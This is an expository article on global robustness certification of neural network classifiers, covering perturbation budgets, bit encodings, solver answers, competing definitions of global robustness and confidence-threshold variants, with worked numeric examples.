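# Global robustness certification of classifiers under a bounded perturbation budget, and how solver time depends on that budget

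## Local robustness, input encodings and flip budgets

Robustness certification proves mathematically that small changes to a classifier's input cannot change its output. A certificate covers every change up to a stated size, whereas testing checks only a sample. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces attempts to verify neural networks back to the early 2000s. The work intensified in the mid-2010s, when researchers found that minimal alterations to a correctly classified input could make even the best networks fail. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

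A local certificate covers the neighbourhood of one chosen input, while a global certificate covers all pairs of neighbouring inputs, usually restricted to pairs where the classifier is confident about one of the two. Both depend on the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed between compared inputs. Increasing the budget can make the solver slower or faster. Papers use ε for several different quantities, so a budget of 1 in one paper may have no equivalent in another.

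A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, made up of features such as a person's age or occupation, and assigns it one label from a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. The confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the winning class leads. For ordinary neural networks, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, take it from the softmax, a function that turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers adding up to 1:

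conf(f(x)) = maxᵢ e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, measure confidence with a simpler ratio. They study logic gate networks, which are trained classifiers made of two-input Boolean gates instead of weighted neurons. The score of a class is the number of its output gates that are on, and the confidence is the highest score divided by the sum of all scores. Scores of 6 and 2 give a confidence of 0.75 by this ratio and about 0.98 by softmax. A threshold of 0.75 therefore sets a different requirement in each paper, and neither confidence measure is the probability that the label is correct.

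A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, for a budget ε and a distance d, if

for every x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x).

The input x stays fixed and only x′ varies. The formula concerns only stability, so a classifier can be robust at an input that it labels wrongly. Some papers also require correctness. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, a 2026 paper on training networks for provable robustness, requires every x′ in the neighbourhood to receive the data point's given label y₀, so a misclassified point fails automatically.

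One can also search for the largest ε at which the formula still holds, called the robustness radius of x. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual procedure, a binary search in which each proof of robustness raises the lower bound on the radius and each violating input lowers the upper bound. For binary inputs, *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness as the smallest number of bit flips that changes the label. It proves that deciding whether this number exceeds a given k is coNP-complete. One can check a counterexample quickly, but no known algorithm rules out all counterexamples in polynomial time for every function.

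### Solvers and their answers

Verifiers use general-purpose solvers for this search, and Leofante and colleagues describe the main families. A SAT solver looks for values that make a formula over true/false variables true. It tries a value for one variable and works out which other values must follow. If it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the cause, then backtracks. An SMT solver adds arithmetic. It uses a SAT solver that treats each inequality, such as x ≥ y or x > 0, as a single true/false variable, then checks whether any numbers satisfy the chosen combination. A mixed-integer solver works with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It first solves the problem without that requirement. If a variable that should be 0 or 1 comes out as 0.5, it splits the problem into one case where the variable is 0 and another where it is 1.

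To prove robustness, the verifier searches for a counterexample. It gives the solver a description of the network and the conditions d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). SAT (satisfiable) means that the solver found an x′ that meets all of these constraints. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that it proved no such x′ exists, so the classifier is robust at x. In a global query, both x and x′ vary, and a SAT answer gives a pair of inputs that violates robustness. The annual competition for neural network verifiers uses the same convention. Its specifications describe counterexamples, so a property is proven when its specification is unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

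The solver may also give no answer, either because it runs out of time or because its method is too coarse to decide. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it, because the organisers can check its counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer has no such simple check, so trust in a certificate rests mostly on the soundness of the method that produced it.

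A method is sound if whatever it proves is true. The meaning of "complete" is less settled. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it confirms every true property. By this definition, a heuristic attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a complete method must produce a counterexample or a proof for any network in finite time. A verifier that is sound and complete in this stricter sense always returns a correct yes or no, given enough time.

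Incomplete methods gain speed by computing with bounds that are sound but loose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) gives the example of a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output is max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). A standard bounding method places the output between 0 and 3, but the true maximum is 2. The bound is tight enough to prove that the output stays below 3.5, but not that it stays below 2.5, which is also true. Asked to verify the 2.5 limit, a verifier relying on the bound alone would have to report "unknown" or raise a false alarm.

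The survey *SoK* (2020), on certified robustness for deep networks, classifies complete verification as NP-complete, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes hard instances as still often infeasible within a reasonable computing budget. Solver time therefore matters as much as the answer, because a complete verifier is only guaranteed to reach an answer if it has enough time.

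Verifiers can also be unsound in practice when networks compute with rounded numbers. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that behave differently in deployment from what the verifier had certified, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The 2026 competition tightened its rules for a related reason. Earlier editions had accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct. Networks built only from Boolean gates avoid rounding errors because every value inside them is exactly 0 or 1, but their inputs must be encoded as bits.

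### Thermometer and one-hot codes

A thermometer code represents a number as a run of ones followed by zeros. Five bits give six levels, from 00000 to 11111. Level 3 is 11100 and level 4 is 11110, so moving up one level flips one bit. In general, the number of bits that differ between two codes equals the difference between their levels.

Real-valued features need thresholds to turn them into bits. *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (2024), a paper on networks that compute with small lookup tables, sets bit i to 1 exactly when the value exceeds the threshold tᵢ, with the thresholds in increasing order. Suppose the thresholds for a person's age are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Ages 31 and 39 both become 11100, so they are zero flips apart, while age 29 becomes 11000, which is one flip from age 31. The change in years, euros or degrees that corresponds to one flip therefore depends on where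 the designer put the thresholds, and so does the meaning of a certificate stated in flips.

Features without an order, such as occupation, get a one-hot code instead, with one bit per category and exactly one bit set to 1. The third of five categories is 00100 and the fourth is 00010. Any change of category flips two bits, so all categories are equally far apart. A one-hot code would suit age poorly, since it would put level 1 as far from level 2 as from level 5.

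Of the 32 five-bit strings, six are valid thermometer codes and five are valid one-hot codes. Kresse and colleagues therefore require both inputs in a query to be well formed. Without that condition, a solver could return a counterexample whose "age" is 01001, a string that no age produces.

Thermometer encoding makes a robustness query easy to state in bits, but it does not make the classifier robust. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a defence and reported significantly higher accuracy on adversarial images. In the same year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported attacks that undid most of the gain. Without adversarial training (training on attacked examples), the encoded models showed no measurable improvement over standard ones. With it, they did worse than models that used adversarial training alone.

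### Per-feature, total and real-valued budgets

Kresse and colleagues limit the flips in each feature separately. If the numerical features of two inputs have levels a₁, …, aₘ and b₁, …, bₘ, the budget ε, a whole number, requires |aᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. All categorical features must be identical.

Other work limits the number of flips across the whole input, which is the Hamming distance. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) applies this limit to handwritten digits reduced to black and white, using a mask that marks at most ε pixels to flip. The problem is combinatorial because there are many ways to choose which bits to flip. An input of 100 free bits has 100 neighbours at distance one, 4,950 at distance two and 161,700 at distance three. For inputs that are not bits, the corresponding measure is the number of coordinates that change, written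 ℓ₀. *FocusBranch* (2026) handles this measure by splitting the set of possible changes into smaller cases and passing the irreducible ones to a mixed-integer solver.

For networks with real-valued inputs, the budget is usually a bound ε on the ℓ∞ distance, which lets all coordinates change at once but none by more than ε. Athavale and colleagues (2024) allow each feature its own tolerance εᵢ and set the distance between two different categories to 1, so any tolerance below 1 keeps a categorical feature fixed. Their experiments use budgets from 0.001 to 1.0, whereas the smallest flip budget that allows any change is 1.

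Like the real-valued budget, the per-feature flip budget limits the change in each coordinate but sets no separate limit on the total, so it is easy to misread as a cap on total flips. With three numerical features, a per-feature budget of 1 allows up to three flips in total. For example, an input with levels 3, 2 and 4 is encoded in five bits per feature as 11100, 11000 and 11110. Moving every feature up one level gives 11110, 11100 and 11111. Each feature changes by one bit, so the Hamming distance between the two inputs is 3.

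A total budget of 3 is not equivalent either. It allows the same move, but it also allows the first feature to go from level 3 to level 0, which a per-feature budget of 1 forbids. If the categories are held fixed and all three levels are well away from the ends of their scales, a total budget of 1 allows 7 possible inputs (counting the original), a per-feature budget of 1 allows 27, and a total budget of 3 allows 63. A total budget of at least 2 can also change a categorical feature, because changing a one-hot code takes two flips.

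### Counting the pairs

A global query concerns pairs of inputs, and for the per-feature budget one can count them exactly. Take one numerical feature with N levels. There are N pairs in which both inputs have the same level. For each difference k from 1 to ε there are N − k pairs in which the first level is higher by k, and as many in which it is lower by k. The number of ordered pairs is therefore

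N + 2[(N − 1) + (N − 2) + … + (N − ε)] = N(2ε + 1) − ε(ε + 1),

for any ε below N. The subtracted term accounts for levels near the ends of the scale, which have fewer neighbours. Six levels and a budget of 1 give 6 · 3 − 2 = 16 pairs: six equal and ten adjacent. Order matters in the count because the global guarantee usually places its confidence condition on only one of the two inputs, so swapping them can turn a violation into a permitted pair.

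The Adult dataset is a standard benchmark, built from census records, for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The version that Kresse and colleagues use has three numerical features, and they sort the values of each into at most 20 buckets. If each bucket corresponds to one bit of the code, a feature with 20 buckets has 21 levels. Since the budget applies to each feature independently, the count for three such features is the cube of the count for one.

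| Per-feature budget ε | Ordered pairs, one feature | Ordered pairs, three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 226,981 |
| 2 | 99 | 970,299 |
| 3 | 135 | 2,460,375 |
| 4 | 169 | 4,826,809 |
| 5 | 201 | 8,120,601 |

Going from ε = 1 to ε = 5 multiplies the number of pairs by about 36. The number at ε = 5 is still under a tenth of the 85,766,121 pairs that exist with no budget. Categorical features multiply every entry in the last column by the number of possible category combinations, because both inputs must share the same combination. This doesn't change the ratios between budgets.

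These counts illustrate the encoding and are not measurements. A single learned clause can rule out many pairs at once, so a solver does not check them one by one, and its running time need not grow with their number. Kresse and colleagues found that solving was generally slowest at ε = 1, the row with the fewest pairs.

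## Why global robustness cannot mean that every input is robust

The obvious way to make robustness global is to take the local definition and let both inputs vary. A classifier f would then be globally robust for a budget ε if

for every x and every x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x).

Almost no useful classifier is robust at every input, because a classifier with two labels switches from one to the other somewhere, and the inputs on either side of the switch are neighbours. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) nevertheless uses robustness at every input as its default definition of global robustness.

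### A walk from one class to another

Suppose that, under the per-feature flip budget with all categorical features held fixed, inputs a and b share the same categories but get different labels. We can turn a into b by moving one numerical feature one level closer to its value in b at each step. Each step flips one bit and gives another well-formed input. If the numerical features have levels a₁, …, aₘ in a and b₁, …, bₘ in b, this takes |a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ| steps. Because a and b have different labels, the label must change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step are one flip apart. This pair violates the property at ε = 1 and at every larger budget, since a larger budget allows every pair that a smaller one does.

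For example, let a have levels 3 and 2 and the label "under $50,000", and let b have levels 5 and 1 and the label "over $50,000". One route goes from (3, 2) to (4, 2), then to (5, 2) and (5, 1). If the label changes at the second step, (4, 2) and (5, 2) break the property. Every route from a to b contains at least one such pair, though different routes may contain different pairs.

For real-valued inputs, we can divide the straight line from a to b into equal pieces no longer than ε. If a and b are 1 apart and ε is 0.03, 34 pieces are enough. Because a and b have different labels, at least one piece has different labels at its two ends. This is true for any positive ε, since a smaller ε only increases the number of pieces.

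Izza and Marques-Silva prove something stronger for real-valued features: there is always one input at which the classifier is not locally robust, however small the positive ε is. Starting from a, every point on the line has a's label up to some point. That point is such an input, because there are inputs with a's label and inputs with another label arbitrarily close to it. Their example is a classifier with one feature, trained on the values 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. It labels all five correctly and switches class at about 0.6946. Its label at 0.7 stays the same under any change smaller than 0.0054, but at the switching point an arbitrarily small decrease changes the label.

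Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, report the same failure for image classifiers and a wider range of perturbations, including changes in brightness. A walk also works for brightness, because brightening any image in small steps, with each pixel capped at white, eventually turns it plain white. A classifier that was robust at every input would therefore have to give every image the same label as the white one.

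In the flip version, a classifier whose label depends only on the categorical features passes at every budget, because it has no two inputs with the same categories and different labels for the walk to connect. Every other classifier has such a pair, so it fails at a budget of 1 or more. In the version of COMPAS (a criminal-justice dataset) that Kresse and colleagues use, seven of the eight features are categorical, so a classifier that ignored the remaining one would pass. On Adult, it would have to ignore three of the seven features. A total flip budget of 2 or more lets categories change too, so only a classifier that gives every input the same label passes.

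Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's claim needs a similar exception. One of their perturbations blackens a small square at the centre of the image, and a classifier that does not use those pixels is unaffected. The walk can also fail if an application excludes so many inputs that no chain of small steps connects the classes. Izza and Marques-Silva assume for their main results that every point in the input space is possible.

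### Does this make certification futile?

Izza and Marques-Silva quote a definition of certified robustness from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which requires that, for any input, one can easily guarantee that the prediction is constant within some region around it. With real-valued features, only a constant classifier meets this definition, so they call attempts at certification "necessarily futile" and efforts to deliver local robustness "misguided". They also criticize the annual verification competition, which samples its test inputs from datasets. In their view, a sample with only "robust" verdicts has missed the non-robust inputs that must exist.

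They also ran the global query on 13 binarised neural networks, eight trained on handwritten digits and five on small colour photographs. The solver received two copies of each network and searched for two inputs that differed in a single value and got different labels. It found such a pair for all 13, in times from 0.24 to 158 seconds, with a median of 2 seconds. The walk argument already guarantees a pair for any network that uses at least two labels, so the experiment mainly shows how quickly the solver can find one. It also shows that the bare definition is a poor test of a classifier, because the answer is SAT every time.

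The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about local robustness doesn't follow from it. A local certificate concerns one input. In the one-feature example, the label at 0.7 survives any change of up to 0.005, despite the failure at 0.6946. The result rules out combining local certificates into a guarantee for every input. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proves a related limit for checks made while a system is running. A globally robust classifier passes these checks on any sequence of inputs, but a sequence without violations doesn't show that the classifier is globally robust.

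The walk argument establishes only that some input is non-robust, not how much of the input space is. At ε = 0.01, the one-feature classifier is non-robust only in a strip about 0.02 wide, which is 2% of the range from 0 to 1. A network could also be non-robust at every input, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) treats that as a separate decision problem.

Izza and Marques-Silva object to limiting a guarantee to likely inputs, because an input distribution inferred from data may be wrong and unlikely inputs can still occur. This is a fair objection to promises of absolute safety, but a weaker property can still be true and useful if it is clear what it leaves out. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several competing definitions of global robustness and concludes that the field still needs a precise one.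 The most direct fix keeps the labels and adds a confidence threshold, so that the guarantee covers only confident predictions, while the alternatives below do not use a threshold.

### Bounding the change in scores

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, ask for similar scores instead of identical labels. With zᵢ(x) for the score of class i and β for the largest tolerated change, their property is

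for all x, x′ in a chosen region: d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies |zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(x′)| < β for every class i.

(Their own notation is δ for the budget and ε for the score tolerance.) Inputs near a decision boundary no longer automatically violate the definition, because one class's score can overtake another's gradually. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use a version of this definition in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, applying it to one output at a time. Their example is an adaptive cruise control system, whose actions should not change drastically between similar situations. There the output is the action itself, so an engineer wants to bound how much it changes.

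The bound doesn't determine whether a classifier's label changes. Suppose two classes score 5.01 and 5.00 at one input, and 5.00 and 5.01 at its neighbour. Each score has moved by 0.01, yet the label is different. If the scores go from 10 and 0 to 7 and 3, each has moved by 3 and the label is the same. The size of β also means little by itself, because dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 makes every change 1,000 times smaller without altering any label. Izza and Marques-Silva object that the property misses what matters in classification, as do Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen.

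The same problem affects Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) points out that any constant above zero allows inputs at distance ε to fall into different classes.

If the winning class leads every other class by at least 2β at x, the score bound protects the label there. Within the budget, the winning class's score falls by less than β and any other class's score rises by less than β, so the winning class stays ahead. But the score bound does not guarantee the 2β lead, so we must check it at each input.

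### Comparing inputs within a category

Another approach divides the inputs by their categorical features and compares only those in the same group. Athavale and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, attribute it to two methods for verifying fairness, one by Khedr and Shoukry and the other by Biswas and Rajan. For robustness, the property becomes

for all x, x′ with the same categories: d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x).

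This definition builds in the exception from the walk argument. The argument still applies within each group, so every input in a group must get the same label. The classifier therefore cannot use its numerical features. Athavale and colleagues make the same criticism, that the approach does not allow continuous inputs alone to separate two classes. The definition also never compares inputs that differ in a category, such as two people with identical numerical features but different occupations, even where the application would count them as similar.

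The restriction is less of a problem for fairness, where the question is whether changing a sensitive attribute, such as gender, changes the decision. Kresse and colleagues set the budget on all other features to zero when they verify fairness. The inputs in each compared pair then differ only in the sensitive attribute, so a classifier can pass by ignoring that attribute and still use features such as age or working hours.

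### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the classifier decline to answer. They add a label ⊥, meaning "no certified prediction", and require that

for all x, x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x′), or f(x) = ⊥, or f(x′) = ⊥.

Any path from one class to another now has to cross a band of ⊥ that is too wide for a single perturbation within the budget to cross. *Position* (2025), a critique of what certified robustness implies for security, describes this as replacing an infinitesimally thin boundary with a margin.

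Leino and colleagues build the band from Lipschitz constants. Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on how much the score of class i can change per unit of input distance, and let j be the winning class at x. The score of ⊥ is

z⊥(x) = maxᵢ≠ⱼ [zᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε].

z⊥ is the strongest rival's score plus the most that the rival could rise and the winner could fall within ε, given their constants. If z⊥ is below the winner's score, no rival can overtake the winner within ε, so the model answers. Suppose the winner scores 5, the strongest rival scores 3, and both constants are 2. At ε = 0.4, z⊥ is 3 + (2 + 2) · 0.4 = 4.6, so the model answers. At ε = 0.6, z⊥ is 5.4, so the model abstains.

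Any answer other than ⊥ comes with a local certificate of radius ε. A local radius of ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε. If two inputs that get answers other than ⊥ are at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so both have the midpoint's label and therefore agree.

Global robustness of this kind leaves some inputs unanswered. In Izza and Marques-Silva's one-feature example, global robustness at ε = 0.1 requires abstaining within 0.05 of the switching point, from about 0.645 to 0.745, even if the Lipschitz bound is exact. The training input 0.7 falls in that band and loses its correct label. Looser bounds widen the band. A model that always abstains satisfies the definition, so Leino and colleagues judge their models by verified-robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that get a correct and certified label. Their models reached 63% on handwritten digits with a Euclidean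 radius of 1.58, better than earlier methods. The other 37% of the images got a wrong label or no certified one.

Ideally the band would contain only inputs that never occur in practice, but that requires the real classes to be well separated. If two people with different correct labels are one flip apart, as can easily happen with census records, a model that is globally robust at a budget of 1 cannot label both correctly.

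### Averaging the distance to a label change

The last group of definitions replaces the yes-or-no property with a number. Shi and colleagues, whose local measure r(x) is the smallest number of bit flips that changes the label of x, average it over all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits:

average robustness = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ r(x).

By the walk argument, the smallest r(x) of any non-constant classifier is 1, but the average r(x) can differ widely between classifiers. For a classifier that outputs the majority value of three bits, changing the label takes two flips from 111 and one flip from 110, 101 or 011. By symmetry, the other four inputs need the same numbers of flips, so the average is (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) · 2 / 8 = 1.25.

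Shi and colleagues compute the average without listing every input by removing inputs from each class in steps. They start with all the inputs labelled 1 and keep only those whose one-flip neighbours all have label 1, which are the inputs with r(x) of at least 2. Repeating the step on what remains gives the inputs with r(x) of at least 3, and so on. In the majority example, the first step leaves only 111 and the second leaves nothing. They then calculate the average from the number of inputs removed at each step, for both labels.

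This requires counting solutions, whereas a SAT solver only looks for one. Shi and colleagues therefore compile the network into a sentential decision diagram, a Boolean circuit with a restricted structure. The inputs to an AND gate share no variables, so their solution counts multiply, and the inputs to an OR gate are never true together, so their counts add. Counting then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but building the circuits is hard because both the compilation and the peeling can take exponential time. Shi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether the average over one class reaches a given value is PP-hard, and so believed to be harder than the yes-or-no search a SAT solver performs.

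They compared two networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 2 in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The networks differed only in their random seeds.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average flips, all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Largest number of flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, but their average robustness over all images differs by a factor of more than three. Most of those images are noise, and on real test digits the factor is only 1.7. The averages also don't show that Network 2 changed its label for some test images after a single flip.

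Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, measure an image's distance as the smallest number of pixel changes that flips its label. They average this distance over a finite test set, so the result gives no guarantee for other images. Their tool raises a lower bound on each image's distance by trying every single pixel, then every pair, and so on. It gets an upper bound by combining the most damaging changes until the label flips. For a small digit network and 5,300 images, the average was 2.1 pixels. This isn't comparable with Shi and colleagues' figures, because Ruan and colleagues let a changed pixel take any shade of grey.

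In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to assess robustness beyond the test set by modelling which inputs are meaningful. They fit a generative program to examples of each class, draw new inputs from it, and estimate the probability that an input has a violating neighbour. Their guarantee limits the error of that estimate with a chosen probability. They also tolerate a small share of violations around each input, because typical networks fail a stricter test. A certified network can therefore still have rare violations, and the guarantee does not cover inputs that the program fails to represent.

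## Global robustness for confident predictions

A confidence threshold lets a classifier change its label somewhere and still satisfy a global property. In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues define a classifier f as globally robust for a budget ε and a threshold κ if

for every x and every x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ imply f(x′) = f(x).

The confidence condition applies only to x, and its neighbour x′ must get the same label whatever its own confidence. Since x and x′ each range over all inputs, the property covers every pair in both orders. Two neighbours with different labels therefore violate it if either has confidence above κ.

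The walk from one class to another still leads to two neighbours with different labels, but this is allowed if the classifier's confidence is at most κ on both. Every input with confidence above κ must lie more than ε away from every input with another label, so confidence must fall to κ or below before the walk reaches a boundary. In a two-class softmax network, confidence does fall to some extent, because the two scores are equal at the boundary and confidence there is 0.5. But if confidence climbs from 0.5 to 0.99 within a distance ε of the boundary, the property fails for any κ below 0.99. In a logic gate network, confidence need not fall near the boundary at all, because flipping one input bit can switch many output gates at once.

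### An invented example with eight levels

Consider an invented classifier with a single feature that has eight levels.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

At ε = 1, levels 3 and 4 are the only neighbours with different labels. Both have confidence 0.55, so they violate the property for any κ below 0.55. At κ = 0.55 neither exceeds the threshold and the property holds, so the lowest safe threshold, κ*, is 0.55. At ε = 2, level 2, which has confidence 0.70, can reach level 4, so κ* rises to 0.70. It rises to 0.85 at ε = 3, because level 1 can reach level 4, and to 0.95 at ε = 4, because level 0 can.

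In general, κ* is the highest confidence of any input that has a differently labelled input within the budget. A larger budget adds pairs and removes none, so κ* never falls as ε grows. As κ* rises, the guarantee covers fewer inputs. Six of the eight levels have confidence above 0.55, four above 0.70, two above 0.85 and none above 0.95, so at ε = 4 the property holds only because it covers no inputs.

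### The idea's origin in security classifiers

Athavale and colleagues credit the use of confidence to *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021), which studied classifiers that detect spam accounts, spam links and cryptojacking (web pages that hijack a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency). Developers usually report local robustness as the share of test inputs that pass. That figure is of little use for malware or spam, where the inputs change after deployment and an attacker can choose ones unlike the test data.

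Attackers in these settings also don't nudge every feature slightly. They change the cheap features as much as they like. One feature of the cryptojacking classifier, for instance, concerns hash functions, and an attacker can evade it by giving the function another name. Chen and colleagues call such features low-cost. Writing p(x) for the classifier's probability that x is malicious, their "high confidence" property is

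for every x and x′ that differ only in low-cost features: p(x) ≥ δ implies that f labels x′ malicious.

They give δ = 0.98 as an example. The classifier may still use low-cost features to improve accuracy on borderline cases, but changing those features alone must not overturn a confident detection.

This property doesn't limit the size of a change, and it applies in only one direction, so a page that changes from benign to malicious doesn't violate it. Chen and colleagues also define a "small neighbourhood" property, which limits the change in each feature, measured in standard deviations. That property bounds the change in score but has no confidence threshold. The 2024 definition combines a limit on the change with a confidence threshold and protects every class.

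A score bound can still be used to prove the high-confidence property. If p is the usual sigmoid function of the score, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.89. The classifier labels an input malicious when its score is at least 0, so if no low-cost change can lower the score by more than 3.89, every input with p(x) ≥ 0.98 stays malicious. Chen and colleagues train towards this stronger condition. A verifier searches for a violating pair, the training procedure adds a constraint that rules the pair out, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds none. Their spam account classifier satisfied five global properties at once, but its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher than a standard model's.

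### Why a violation takes two runs

In the eight-level example with ε = 2 and κ = 0.60, the classifier outputs A with confidence 0.70 on level 2. A classifier that always answers A could give the same output and would have no violations. On level 4, the classifier outputs B with confidence 0.55, which a classifier that always answers B could also give. Neither output alone is evidence of a fault, but together they prove one, because the two levels are within ε of each other and have different classes, and the confidence on level 2 exceeds κ.

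Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the general theory in *Hyperproperties*. Some requirements apply to each run of a system separately, such as "never write to the network after reading a file". Others, which they call hyperproperties, depend on how several runs relate. A hyperproperty is k-safety if any violation can be shown conclusively with at most k runs. Confidence-based global robustness is therefore a two-safety property, since showing a violation takes two outputs. The score bound that Fukuda and colleagues verify is two-safety for the same reason, whether or not the classifier is confident.

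Some hyperproperties have no such limit. For example, no finite set of slow runs can disprove a cap on the mean response time over all runs, because enough quick runs could still bring the mean under the cap. Local robustness, by contrast, can be disproved with one run. The input x and its label are known before the search begins, so a single x′ with another label is enough.

Most verifiers can only check properties of single runs. Self-composition gets around this by joining two copies of the system, with separate variables, into one larger system. One run of the larger system contains a run of each copy, and Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies. For a classifier, the larger system takes the pair (x, x′) and outputs both sets of scores. The verifier then searches for a pair that satisfies

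d(x, x′) ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ and f(x) ≠ f(x′).

An UNSAT answer proves the property, but the query needs a second copy of the network and a search in which neither input is fixed. In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues report that local verifiers can handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers of the confidence-based property could handle at most tens.

### Three measures of confidence

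The definition works with any measure of confidence. Besides the softmax probability of Athavale and colleagues and the share of active output gates of Kresse and colleagues, a third measure is the gap between the top two scores, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use. For an input that the classifier puts in class c, the gap is

z_c(x) − max_{j≠c} z_j(x).

They require the gap to be at least δ, while the other two groups require a confidence strictly above κ. In the eight-level example, "at least" would make a threshold of 0.55 fail and every higher threshold pass, so the safe thresholds would have a lower limit of 0.55 but no lowest value. They also set a separate δ for each class, which can reveal that a network is more easily fooled about one digit than another. A "targeted" version of their property only forbids the prediction from changing to one chosen class, so a designer can allow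 a perturbed image of a dog to be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

The same scores can look very different under the three measures:

| Class scores | Softmax probability | Gap | Share of active bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 13, 11 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.00 |

Adding 10 to both scores lowers the share but does not change the softmax or the gap. Adding two more losing classes lowers the softmax and the share but does not change the gap. In the last row, a single active output gate gives a share of 1, the highest possible, even though the gap is the smallest in the table.

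No formula can convert a threshold on the share into an equivalent threshold on the gap or the softmax, because the measures rank the same outputs in different orders. With exactly two classes, a softmax probability of κ does correspond to a gap of ln(κ/(1 − κ)), so 0.75 corresponds to about 1.10. With ten classes, a gap of 2 can occur with any softmax probability from 0.45 to just under 0.88, depending on the eight lowest scores.

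Even thresholds on the same measure are hard to compare between networks, because rescaling a network's scores changes its gaps and softmax probabilities without changing any label. A network with a lower κ* is therefore not necessarily more robust. Comparing how many realistic inputs exceed each network's threshold would be more informative.

### The symmetric variant

The 2024 definition counts a violation even when the classifier is very unsure about x′. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues called this version asymmetric and proposed a symmetric one, which requires both inputs to be confident:

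for every x and every x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε, conf(f(x)) > κ and conf(f(x′)) > κ imply f(x′) = f(x).

The symmetric property follows from the asymmetric one. If two inputs are within the budget and both have confidence above κ, the asymmetric property gives them the same label, because it requires only one of them to be above κ. The argument also works for any higher threshold.

The symmetric property does not imply the asymmetric one, which the paper proves with a tiny network. Its input is one number x, its two class scores are x and 0, and its label changes at x = 0. The confidence exceeds 0.75 only when x is further than ln 3, about 1.10, from zero. Two confident inputs with different labels are therefore more than 2 ln 3, about 2.20, apart, so the symmetric property holds at ε = 1.5 and κ = 0.75. The asymmetric property fails at the same values because the input 1.1 has confidence just above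 0.75, and −0.4, which is only 1.5 away, has the other label.

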